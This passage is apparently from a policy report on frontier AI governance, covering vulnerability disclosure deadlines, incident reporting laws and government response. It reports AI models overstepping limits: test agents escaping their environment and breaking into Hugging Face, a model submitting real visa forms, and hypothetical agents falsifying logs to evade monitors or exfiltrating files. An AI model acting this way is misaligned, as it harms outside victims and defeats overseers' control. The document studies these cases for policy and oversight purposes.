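Applicants for the two higher tiers must confirm that they do background checks and control the devices their staff use, and must show evidence of their security work. Anthropic bans some uses in every tier, such as extortion and mass destruction of data. Existing Glasswing members move into Specialized Access, although Anthropic advises most operators of critical infrastructure to apply for the lowest tier. Some early members may therefore have fewer restrictions than similar organisations that apply today.

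### When a flaw becomes public

A developer that finds flaws in other people's software also has to decide when to publish them. Anthropic's May update describes the usual convention, which its own policy followed. The finder publishes 90 days after discovering the flaw or, if a patch appears before then, about 45 days after the patch. The wait after a patch gives users time to install it before attackers can read how the flaw works.

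The policy's wording was less clear. Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, pointed out that one passage promised details after 90 days or after a patch, "whichever comes first", while another promised a 45-day wait after a patch. The passages are consistent if the first refers to a brief notice and the second to full technical details. In June, Garrity also found ten flaws that Anthropic had still not published after the 90-day deadline.

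In November Anthropic shortened its disclosure periods for flaws it reports on or after 1 January 2027. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, maintainers will have 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 for others, and Anthropic will generally wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full details. Maintainers making progress can ask for 14 more days. If attackers are already using a flaw, the target is seven days.

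| Serious flaw, counted from discovery | Current periods | New periods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patched on day 10 | Day 55 | Day 40 |
| Patched just before the deadline | About day 135 | About day 60 |
| Never patched | Day 90 | Day 30 |

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for serious flaws in widely used software, is shortening its 90-day disclosure deadline more gradually than Anthropic, to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. Anthropic and Google both argue that if one model can find a flaw, someone else is increasingly likely to find it too, so keeping it secret for three months no longer protects users. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) sets no fixed deadline by default.

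Critics worry about the people who have to write the patches. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who expects maintainers to eventually "burn out and give up". Suppose a volunteer project receives 20 serious reports at once and can fix two a week. It would need 70 days to fix them all, which fits within a 90-day deadline. If the deadline were 30 days, it would have fixed only about eight by then, and the other twelve could become public without a patch.

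Anthropic says it will not send a project large numbers of reports without first trying to agree on a manageable pace. That should prevent the worst cases, but only by holding back reports of some flaws, which the maintainer won't know about in the meantime. A shorter deadline works best for a company that could patch quickly but doesn't want to.

### The race with open-weight models

Under the current periods, a flaw that its maintainer patches on day 89 may stay unpublished until day 134. In July 2026 UK AISI estimated that two leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. Suppose such a model could find the same flaw as soon as it matched the model that found it first. With a four-month gap, that would happen around day 122, twelve days before publication, and with a seven-month gap, around day 213, 79 days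 after publication.

That calculation favors defenders because it assumes that the first model found the flaw as soon as it was able to. If the discovery came 60 days later, publication would move to day 194. The faster open-weight model would then have had 72 days to find the flaw before the details were published, and the slower one would catch up only 19 days after publication.

The publication date matters less than it seems, though, because attackers can learn a lot from the patch itself, and users aren't safe until they install it. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how the security analyst Himanshu Anand used a language model to turn a patch for React, a web framework, into a working attack in half an hour. So a user who waits until day 134 to install a patch released on day 89 could be exposed for 45 days, even if nobody publishes the details.

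Patching capacity is the largest omission. Between 22 May and 2 November, the number of possible flaws on Anthropic's dashboard rose from 23,019 to 37,966, while the number it had reported to maintainers rose from 1,596 to 5,087. The list grew by more than four possible flaws for every one reported. The later figure may cover a slightly wider set of models, and some possible flaws will be false, but reviewers had confirmed 94% of those they checked. Most of these flaws will probably still be unpatched when open-weight models catch up.

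Attackers may also not need to wait for a model that matches the frontier on AISI's tasks. Anand reported a flaw in an online shop and learned he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks. Researchers had agreed to keep a Linux flaw secret for five days, but others found and published the same kind of flaw within hours. The security company AISLE found that small, public models could reproduce much of Mythos Preview's analysis of some flaws. Forecast International objects that this was an easier task, since Mythos Preview had already shown where to look. AISLE's result is weak evidence about finding flaws from scratch, but it suggests that a partial leak could help an attacker with a much less capable model.

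### Who should choose the recipients

Soon after Glasswing launched, the security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie objected to it in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security. They agree that Anthropic seemed to be trying to act responsibly and that letting large vendors patch first was sensible. But they think a private company should not decide alone which infrastructure gets protection first, because people who depend on a hospital or power grid that it overlooks have no say. They also argue that fifty companies lack the expertise of the wider research community, especially in areas such as medical devices and industrial control systems.

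They also complain that outsiders could see Anthropic's successes but not how often the model was wrong. Anthropic has since partly answered this by publishing the results of its reviews. For each finding it has reported or plans to report, it also publishes a hash, a code computed from the finding's details. When Anthropic later releases the details, anyone can check that they match the hash. This makes it hard to alter a finding afterwards, but it doesn't show whether unpublished findings are real, and it doesn't cover what partners find in their own products. After the May update, Schneier was still unsatisfied. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, published on Schneier on Security, called the lack of details a big problem and disputed that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

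Anthropic's argument for choosing quickly is that time was short. In June it expected many other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. A public consultation on who should get access could have taken up much of that period. Anthropic also wrote in April that an independent body might be best placed to do this work in the medium term, so the two sides disagree more about what to do until then than about the final arrangement.

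Aspen Digital, a policy programme of the Aspen Institute, published a proposal for such an arrangement. Under the proposal, public rules would set out who is eligible, what participants must do, in what order they get access, who coordinates the process and who defines the rules. Eligibility would depend on how much harm a disruption could do and on whether an organisation's technology would yield useful findings. Participants would have to handle the model securely and share what they learn. Its authors all work at Comcast, which could benefit from early access, but their argument about competition applies to any industry. If one of two rival companies gets the model and nobody explains why, the other cannot tell whether it was passed over because it was a greater security risk or because it lacked connections.

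Anthropic's October programme does fairly well on the first three questions. It publishes the requirements for each tier and a target time for most decisions, and rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. It does much worse on the last two. Anthropic writes the rules, decides most applications itself and can withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. The US government helps review applications for the highest tier. This is an improvement, but it also gives one government influence over which foreign power companies and banks get the model. An independent appeal for rejected applicants would be an easy improvement.

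### Why biology is harder

Staged release works much less well for a model that could help someone make a dangerous virus. Mythos Preview's partners could fix a flaw in their code and send the patch to millions of computers. A vaccine maker with early access to a biology model might design a vaccine faster, but would still have to test, manufacture and distribute it. Even a good vaccine might protect against only one of the many viruses the model could help make.

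For biological threats, the closest equivalent to a software patch may be an update to the screening that DNA synthesis companies apply to orders. This could stop a customer from buying a particular dangerous sequence, but only from companies that screen and know what to look for. The developer might be able to give those companies that information without giving them the model.

Publishing details of a biological threat is also more dangerous than publishing a software flaw. A software flaw loses most of its value to attackers once everybody has installed the patch, so it makes sense to set a deadline for disclosing it. Instructions for making a biological virus may stay dangerous for decades, so no fixed waiting period, such as 30 or 90 days, would make them safe to publish.

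Information about biological threats is also harder to share in private than information about cyberattacks. Hersman explains in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026) that cyberattacks are common, and that government and industry already have ways to warn each other about them. Biological attacks are rare, much of what governments know about the threat is classified, and governments have no established channel with AI companies. A developer might also break export control laws by passing on a finding that could help someone build a weapon. Since the penalties can be criminal, its lawyers may advise it to tell nobody.

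Hersman proposes a permanent centre where government and company staff with security clearances could share such findings, with legal protection for companies that act in good faith. She would start with biology. Clearing private-sector staff is slow, so the centre needs to exist before a developer has something urgent to share. Until it does, a developer with an alarming biology result would probably do better to restrict the model and warn a few officials than to look for fifty partners.

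## Reporting incidents and near-misses

A developer that finds a dangerous ability in its model can largely choose whom to warn. Once the model has done some damage, the developer may have only days to file a legally required report, depending on how the law defines an incident. The American definitions leave out several of the events that caused the most alarm in 2026.

### Which events count

SB 53 requires frontier developers of any size to report a "critical safety incident". The enacted text, which AGORA reproduces, lists four kinds:

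- Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to elicit it does not count.

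Catastrophic risk again means the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. Deception is therefore the only kind of incident that a developer must report before anyone is harmed or a disaster happens. If a criminal gang copied the weights of a model that can attack power grids, laws on data breaches might apply, but SB 53 would not require a report until the theft led to an injury or a catastrophe. A warning would be most useful before then.

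New York's RAISE Act lists the same four kinds of incident in almost the same words. The EU's AI Act uses a broader term, "serious incident", which covers even a single death. The EU's Code of Practice also sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of a model's weights, even if no one is hurt.

The broadest definition is in the voluntary US guidance of 16 October, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). A control incident depends on what the agent does to its operator's limits, so an event can qualify even if it never affects anyone outside the company. It need not involve hacking either. The agencies' examples include an agent that makes an unauthorised payment, contacts a stranger or moves machinery. (Their full term is "SI control incident", because a recent executive order tells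 agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.)

| | What the developer reports | Deadline | What starts the clock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Discovering the incident |
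| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Critical safety incident, defined as in California | 72 hours; 24 hours for the same imminent risk | Determining that an incident has occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe so |
| European Union, AI Act and Code of Practice | Serious incident: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | Under the Code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for the rest | Learning that the model was involved |
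| US federal guidance | Control incident or near-miss | None | Nothing, since reporting is voluntary |

The EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but it doesn't set a deadline in days. The specific deadlines come from the Code of Practice, so they apply only to its signatories.

The federal definition covers only "significant" actions, and the agencies have left a common severity scale to future work. They recommend that each developer set its own criteria and severity scores in advance. Two companies could therefore see the same behaviour and disagree in good faith about whether it was an incident.

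### Actions that an attacker caused

The federal definition also excludes actions that an attacker caused, whether through a command hidden in a web page or through a backdoor deliberately built into the model.

A developer often won't know at first whether an attacker was involved in an incident. Suppose Larkspur, an invented developer, notices that one of its agents has sent a customer's files to an unknown server. An attacker may have hidden a command in something the agent read, or the agent may have sent the files without any such command, as a quick way to finish its task. The engineers can't tell which until they have traced everything the agent read, and waiting for the answer could delay Larkspur's report by a week. Both causes could also be present. For example, a hidden command might ask for one file, and the agent might send the whole folder and then delete the log.

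The guidance leaves some room for interpretation, since it says only that instructed actions are not the "primary cause" of a control incident. A safer rule would be to treat every such event as a control incident and correct the report if evidence of an attacker turns up, because a wrong label does little harm for a few days.

Human error makes it harder to decide whether an attack was uninstructed. Some of Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations during tests in 2026. According to TechRadar, the models had been told that they were in an offline simulation, but the test machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner. If the operator told a model to attack a target that turned out to be real, the attack probably still counts as uninstructed, because the guidance's examples include an agent exploiting a misconfiguration that a person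 introduced. But a company that wanted to avoid the label could argue that the model was following instructions.

A TechRadar contributor, whose company sells security services, complains that the definition suits the developer more than the victim. He argues that both cases are break-ins to the victim, and advises victims to report them that way. NIST's guidance may eventually cover more of these cases. The agency plans to update its general guide to incident response and is considering a separate part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

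### When the clock starts

California gives developers 15 days to report, counted from "discovering the critical safety incident". According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), this means they must report only once an incident has definitely happened. New York's reporting period can start earlier, when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened.

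Suppose that on 1 June 2027 an alert suggests that Larkspur's new model has been falsifying its activity logs to hide from the company's monitors. By 4 June engineers have found enough false entries to make this the likely explanation. On 25 June, after a full investigation, the company formally concludes that a critical safety incident has occurred.

| Rule | Report due |
| --- | --- |
| New York | 7 June |
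| California, if discovery means having good evidence | 19 June |
| California, if discovery means reaching a conclusion | 10 July |

Under the last reading, Larkspur gets more time if it investigates more slowly. New York's wording mostly prevents this by requiring the developer to report within 72 hours of a determination "or" within 72 hours of having grounds for a reasonable belief, but it does not state that the earlier date applies. A court would probably read it that way, because otherwise the words about reasonable belief would add almost nothing.

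In both states, the 24-hour rule applies only when "a critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, so the event must already qualify as a critical safety incident. If an agent took control of a hospital's ventilation system but had not yet hurt anyone, the event would fit none of the four kinds of critical safety incident unless the agent had also deceived its developer in the process. The 24-hour duty would then not literally apply. A responsible company would call the hospital and the police anyway, but the law should not depend on that in the most urgent case it covers.

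These deadlines don't make companies detect incidents sooner. Anthropic took 72 days to detect the false tip to the Philadelphia police. If that had been a critical safety incident, New York's deadline would have fallen about 75 days after the tip.

### Who must be told

California's law requires the developer to report to the Office of Emergency Services, and New York's requires a report to the new office in the Department of Financial Services. A report due within 24 hours goes to whichever authority is appropriate for the danger, such as the police. Neither law requires the developer to tell the victim, though other laws may if the agent has taken personal data.

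The federal guidance is better on this point. According to National Law Review, it recommends that developers notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including organisations the agent only passed through on its way elsewhere. It also recommends giving the victims' security teams timelines and transcripts of what the agent did. Victims need to be told quickly because companies delete old logs, typically after 90 days according to TechRadar. Australia heard from OpenAI 84 days after a breach. A victim told that late, with a 90-day retention policy, would have six days left to save its records of the first day.

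NIST, the NSA and CISA ask developers to meet their legal duties first, including any duty to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA. Developers should then voluntarily tell CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center about control incidents and near-misses. Where appropriate, they should also tell the public "as early as feasible", according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. In the same month, the White House task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, but its statement is not law. A federal reporting process is in preparation.

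Victims of cyber incidents may soon have a federal duty to report them. A 2022 law known as CIRCIA will require many operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred. CISA's rule to implement the law was still under White House review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). If an AI agent broke into a power company after the rule took effect, the government might learn of it from the company even if the AI's developer had no duty to report it.

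California and New York also accept incident reports from the public, including victims. The state offices must review developers' reports, but reviewing anyone else's is optional.

### What goes in the report

Both states require the same four things: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Larkspur could meet the requirement by writing, "On 1 June 2027 a frontier model falsified its activity logs during internal use. This subverted our monitoring and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk." Larkspur would not have to explain the cause, what the model was hiding, whether other models had done the same, or how it planned to respond.

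A short form makes sense for a first report, because a company in the middle of an emergency should not be spending its time on a long one. The weakness is that a developer that learns more "may" file an amended report in either state, but does not have to. The EU's Code is stricter. Signatories describe the harm, the chain of events and their response, send updates at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

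The federal guidance recommends that voluntary reports focus on what the agent did without permission and why, not only on which system it compromised. An account of how an agent came to treat bypassing a security barrier as part of its task could help any company that trains agents, whereas a list of stolen passwords helps only the victim.

The explanation needs good evidence, so the guidance also recommends preserving the model's weights, the test environment, tamper-resistant logs and records of the actions that the controls blocked. People should verify the key facts, and developers should cross-check them with models from a different family, because a model from the same family might share the fault under investigation.

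### When work may resume

Developers in California and New York do not have to stop work because they have filed a report. Larkspur could send its two-sentence report and continue the same training run that afternoon, unless it had committed to stopping in its own safety framework. SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they respond to critical safety incidents, and the state can fine them for breaking those frameworks. A company that commits in its framework to pausing after an incident therefore has a duty to pause that a company with a vaguer framework does not have.

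The federal guidance recommends resuming only if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk. Staff should first check that the monitoring and shutdown systems work and that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, perhaps by replaying what the agent did. They should also record the decision and the remaining risk.

The written record may be the most useful part, because an executive who must sign a statement of the remaining risk will probably ask harder questions first. But the leaders who sign it also want the model finished. The guidance recommends working with outside auditors and evaluators but does not give them a veto over the restart.

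### Why the Hugging Face break-in was not reportable

In July 2026 two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

The incident did not meet most of the definition because it caused too little harm. The parts about model weights and loss of control require death or injury, and none was reported, so they could not apply however completely OpenAI had lost control of its agents. The part about catastrophic risk comes closer to applying. SB 53 lists a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control, among the ways a catastrophe could happen. The agents seem to have done both, but the break-in caused far less harm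 than 50 serious injuries or $1 billion of damage. A lawyer could argue that a catastrophic risk can materialise on a small scale and that any resulting harm then counts, but this stretches the wording a long way.

The two sides could most easily have disagreed about the remaining category, deception, which requires no injury. An agent can escape a test environment without deceiving the people who run it, for example by finding a gap in a firewall, but it may have deceived them if it disguised its traffic or falsified a log. The deception would also have to demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, and SB 53 sets no standard for judging this. OpenAI could have argued that the agents were taking part in an evaluation, but this defence is weaker because the exception covers tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, and this one was designed to measure hacking skill.

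New York's shorter deadline would not have helped, because its law uses the same definition. Applying the rules to other events shows how much the definition matters. Only the answer on Hugging Face under California's law comes from an authority, and the others are plain readings of the rules.

| Event | California and New York | EU Code | Federal guidance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Not reportable | Probably reportable within 5 days | Control incident |
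| A model files real visa applications during a test | Not reportable | Probably not reportable | Control incident |
| A thief copies a model's weights, with no injuries | Not reportable | Reportable within 5 days | Ordinary cybersecurity incident |
| An agent tries to leave its test environment and a firewall stops it | Not reportable, unless it deceived its developer in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk | Not reportable | Near-miss |

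*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an incident in which an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete applications there between May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic reported the episode voluntarily. The incident did little harm, but regulators would want to know about an agent that treats a live government website as a substitute for a broken test page.

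### Attempts to change SB 53

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. It was the first major developer to call for changes to the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for "potential serious incidents", meaning conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls.

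This definition would fit the Hugging Face case much better than the current one, because it requires no injury and the word "could" covers some near-misses. It would still miss the visa applications, since the model bypassed no security control to submit a public form. The larger problem is that OpenAI wanted the law to require "monitoring", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. That wouldn't oblige anyone to report incidents, so the amendment would need to require both.

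OpenAI's emphasis on models in training may also be misleading. SB 53 already covers incidents before release, and its report form includes a question about internal use. The break-in fell outside the law because it did not meet its harm requirement, so extending the law to earlier stages without changing that requirement would have made little difference.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, argued instead that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have required a report within 72 hours of certain events that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including a model acting autonomously in a way no user had requested. OpenAI would then have had to argue about whether the break-in increased that risk, and could not have relied only on the absence of injuries.

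No amendment appears to have become law. OpenAI made its request ten days before the legislative session ended. On 10 November, Singer and colleagues said California still needed to get the government enough information about serious incidents. The law's own review process may not help much, because it doesn't require a review of the definition of a critical safety incident. The state's Department of Technology must only consider, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. New York's new office can recommend changes to any part of the state's law, starting with its first annual report in 2028.

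Federal rules could also change what California requires. The Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law or guidance document as a substitute for SB 53's reporting rules if the federal standards are at least roughly as strict. A developer that chose to follow the substitute and then failed to meet it would be breaking state law, so voluntary federal guidance could become binding for companies that opted in. The October guidance probably doesn't qualify, because it has no deadlines.

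### Broad duties and candour

A law covering every event in the table would be easy to write, but the main argument against it is that developers might become less honest. A good incident report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers already knew. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor would want the same information.

California and New York exempt incident reports from their public records laws. Journalists therefore can't get the reports through records requests, but the exemption doesn't stop a court from ordering a company to hand over its own copy in a lawsuit. In California, the Office of Emergency Services can pass reports to state agencies. The Attorney General can also share reports, and is the official who sues developers for breaking the law. A company that reports an incident frankly may be admitting that it broke its own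 safety framework.

The fines do little to outweigh this. Suppose a large developer is unsure whether it has to report an event and thinks there is a 50% chance that the state will find out if it stays silent. California's maximum penalty for failing to report is $1 million, so silence costs the developer at most $500,000 on average. If reporting adds just a 1% chance of losing a $100 million lawsuit, reporting costs $1 million on average. The probabilities and the size of the lawsuit are invented, and the calculation leaves out the anger of a jury that learns of a cover-up. Still, fear of the fine is unlikely to be the main reason a company with billions in revenue reports.

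Lawyers' advice may also make reports less useful. National Law Review predicts that the federal practices will become a benchmark for whether a developer behaved reasonably, and that the new definitions will appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. It notes that the guidance doesn't address legal privilege, which can keep communications with lawyers out of court, and suggests running investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate. A company can lose that protection by showing the material to outsiders, so its lawyers have a reason to withhold analysis that the guidance encourages it to share with victims and the government.

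The Frontier Model Forum worries that reporting requirements could discourage companies from voluntarily sharing information with each other. New York's reporting deadline could have this effect. If a Larkspur engineer tells a rival, "We think our model has been hiding things from us," that message is good evidence that Larkspur had, on that date, the reasonable belief that starts the clock. A cautious lawyer might tell the engineer to say nothing until the company has decided whether to file a report, which would delay a warning that another developer could have used the same day.

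The Forum's other worry, that trivial reports will bury serious ones, seems weaker for actual incidents than for near-misses. TechRadar counts roughly 30 incidents that four developers disclosed between July and October 2026, and its author's own tally is over 80. Even the higher figure is about 20 a month, which a small office could read. But if developers ran a million agent tasks a month and controls blocked a forbidden action in one task out of a thousand, there would be 1,000 near-misses a month. Developers could report the serious ones in full and give monthly totals for the rest.

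### Protected channels for near-misses

Near-misses are worth collecting because they are much more common than incidents. Suppose one escape attempt in 50 gets past every control. After 50 attempts, a developer that studies only the successful escapes will have about one case to learn from. If it also studies the failed attempts, it will have 50, and it may notice that 30 of them got past every control except the same one. It could then strengthen that control before another attempt gets past it.

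*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a 2026 paper from the think tank GovAI, recommends extending reporting rules to near-misses and finding ways to encourage early and candid reports, according to Hoefer. The federal guidance has created a channel for reporting near-misses. It can do little to encourage early and candid reports, because voluntary guidance cannot stop a court from admitting a report as evidence.

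Aviation has had a protected reporting channel since the 1970s. In the United States, pilots, controllers and others can report mistakes and close calls to NASA, which removes their names and analyses the reports. NASA cannot punish them. The Federal Aviation Administration can, but it generally waives penalties for a person who unintentionally broke a rule and reported it to NASA within ten days. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents, and airlines must still report accidents to investigators.

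The anonymity that protects pilots in this system would rarely work for AI companies. Removing a pilot's name from a report leaves many thousands of pilots who could have written it, but there are only a handful of frontier developers. A report about a model with an unusual design would identify its developer to anyone who follows the industry. Protecting these companies would therefore require limits on how others can use their reports.

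CIRCIA already keeps the cyber incident reports it requires from being used as evidence in court, along with any documents a company created solely to prepare them. Logs and emails that existed anyway remain available to the other side, so a victim can still prove its case. The same rule would work well for near-misses at AI developers. Larkspur could write frankly about a failed control without the report becoming evidence against it, and a court could still examine the control's records. The protection should not cover knowingly false reports. It should also expire if the developer waits too long to file, or companies will file only once a lawsuit looks likely.

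There is less reason to be lenient with a company when an incident has already hurt someone, because it owes the victims an explanation even if it is reluctant to give one. Developers would probably disclose more under a short list of mandatory reports with firm deadlines, combined with a broad, protected channel for near-misses, than under one broad duty with small fines. The list would need to be longer than SB 53's, and should at least add break-ins at other organisations and the theft of a model's weights.

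### Employees who speak up

Every rule so far relies on the company to recognise an incident and report it. Employees can report what their employer won't, but they risk being punished for it. SB 53 bans retaliation against "covered employees" who disclose information about catastrophic risks or breaches of the law. They can sue if their employer retaliates, according to National Law Review, whereas only the Attorney General can sue over a missing incident report. Employees' reports are exempt from the public records law, but from 2027 the Attorney General will publish anonymised information about the reports every year.

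The protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A data-centre engineer who notices strange network traffic may not qualify and would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The high threshold for harm also limits the protection. An employee who wanted to tell the state about a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would need good reason to believe that it revealed a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53. The company's silence was not a violation, because it had no duty to report the break-in. She would therefore have to judge the danger herself before knowing whether the law protected her.

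The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. An employee in New York can use the state's public reporting form, but would depend on general labour law if the company fired her for reporting.

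## Receiving a report and organising the government's response

When a developer or an employee sends a report, someone in government has to register it, check it, decide how urgent it is and pass it to people who can reduce the danger. Those people have to decide what to do, and someone should then tell the sender what they decided. Each step can fail without anyone outside government noticing. An unregistered report can sit in one official's inbox for weeks, and a company that never hears back doesn't know whether to keep restricting access to its model or whether another report would be worth the effort.

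### One office to receive reports

Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities, a 2024 proposal by O'Brien and colleagues, divides this work among finders, a coordinator and defenders. A dual-use capability is one that could do serious harm but may also help defenders. Finders are whoever discovers the capability, such as a developer, a contracted evaluator, an independent researcher or a government tester. The coordinator, preferably a US government office, sorts their reports for the defenders.

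A finder's report would list the dangerous-capability tests, their results, the model's safeguards and the computing power used to train it. It would leave out the model's design, training data and training methods, because defenders don't need these details and a thief would want them.

The coordinator's staff check that a "bioweapons" result really concerns biology, rank the report and send it to a working group of agencies, companies and outside experts. One agency leads each group. The proposal's tentative leads are:

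| Threat | Lead |
| --- | --- |
| Cyberattacks | CISA |
| Biological weapons | Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) |
| Chemical weapons | Department of Homeland Security |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | National Nuclear Security Administration |
| Deception and political manipulation | CISA |
| Models that act on their own | A team inside the coordinator's office |

No agency's existing duties covered models that act on their own, so O'Brien and colleagues assigned them to the coordinator until a more suitable body could be found. Many of the incidents that caused alarm in 2026 fall into this category.

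With a single office, a finder doesn't have to work out which of a dozen agencies to call. The office can also use one form and gain experience reading it. But it would give spies a single, very attractive target, and if it were slow, it would delay everything. The proposal therefore asks for strict security and lets companies keep their direct contacts in other agencies.

O'Brien and colleagues propose ranking reports with a method adapted from the one CISA uses for software flaws. Staff would choose an action for each report rather than a score from 1 to 10. The actions range from "Track", for reports they only need to watch, to "Act", for the most pressing. The choice would depend on questions such as how many people the reported ability could hurt and how easily someone could use it. Officials would have to agree in advance on what each answer means, because one might call a danger "high"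 at 10 expected deaths and another only at 1,000. The President and the National Security Council would also hear about any threat that could kill hundreds of people.

O'Brien and colleagues found no obvious agency to host the coordinator. CISA already runs a system for sharing information about cyber threats. CAISI has more AI expertise, and companies might be more open with it because its parent institute, NIST, is not a regulator. The Energy Department has classified laboratories.

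### Larkspur's virus result

Under current law, Larkspur, the invented developer, could keep its February 2027 virus result to itself until it released the model in August. Suppose instead that Congress has adopted the 2024 design, made such reports mandatory and chosen CAISSI as coordinator.

| Date in 2027 | Decision | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 24 February | Report the result | Larkspur's head of safety |
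| 24 February | Register the report and classify it as biological | CAISSI's duty officer |
| 25 February | Rank it "Attend", one step below "Act" | CAISSI's triage team |
| 26 February | Call the working group together and order a repeat of the test | HHS |
| 8 March | Accept the result as real | HHS |
| 9 March | Raise the rank to "Act" and tell the National Security Council | HHS and CAISSI |
| 12 March | Warn companies that make DNA to order, and ask Larkspur to restrict the model | HHS |
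| 15 March | Agree to the restrictions | Larkspur's chief executive |
| 2 April | Tell Larkspur what the group did, and keep the case open | CAISSI |

The triage team starts with "Attend" because the only evidence is one test by the company itself. Repeating the test takes ten days because the working group has to find out whether the model's instructions would work in a laboratory. In the proposal's own biological scenario, the lead agency does this in a military lab. An independent researcher might not be able to, since verifying a dangerous ability can be a crime.

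The DNA companies get their warning 16 days after Larkspur reports and 34 days before its next regular filing in California, but they may still need months to act on it. O'Brien and colleagues imagine an AI tool that designs viruses unlike any known one, so screening software that looks for similar sequences would let the orders through. Agencies and companies would have to develop screening that recognises what a sequence does. Meanwhile, other government scientists could use the same tool to work on vaccines.

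The decision of 15 March is the weak point, because HHS can ask Larkspur to restrict the model but the proposal gives it no power to require this. If the chief executive refused, the government would have no way to stop the release, even with a confirmed finding and a working group in place.

CAISSI keeps the case open because danger can also grow in small steps. Several experts interviewed by O'Brien and colleagues worried about this. If Larkspur's next models succeeded at the same test 10%, 14%, 19% and 25% of the time, no single report would look like an emergency. An official with all four reports in one file would see that the success rate had more than doubled.

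### When to involve other countries

The 2024 proposal is designed for one government and leaves cross-border sharing to later research. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of that problem by proposing eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs international coordination. An assessor works through them in order and reaches one of three results: escalate (mobilise other countries), alert (inform them or offer support) or discard.

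| Question | Threshold | If it is met |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Did AI help cause the incident? | Any causal role, even if confidence is low | Continue; otherwise discard |
| 2. Is the AI system in scope? | No field is excluded, including the military | Continue |
| 3. Is there an immediate danger? | Expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; uncontained theft of a dangerous model's weights; or a developer that cannot confirm it can stop its system | Escalate |
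| 4. Is it part of a pattern? | A related incident with the same root cause within about 30, 60 or 90 days | Assess the incidents together |
| 5. Is the harm severe? | Level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale | Escalate |
| 6. Is it crossing borders? | Harm in two or more countries, or harm spreading across a border that is irreversible or needs action abroad to contain | Escalate; alert for other spread across borders |
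| 7. Has it done permanent damage? | Irreversible harm in one country with consequences for others | Escalate |
| 8. Was it a near miss? | It would have reached level 4 or 5, and could happen with other developers or in other countries | Alert |

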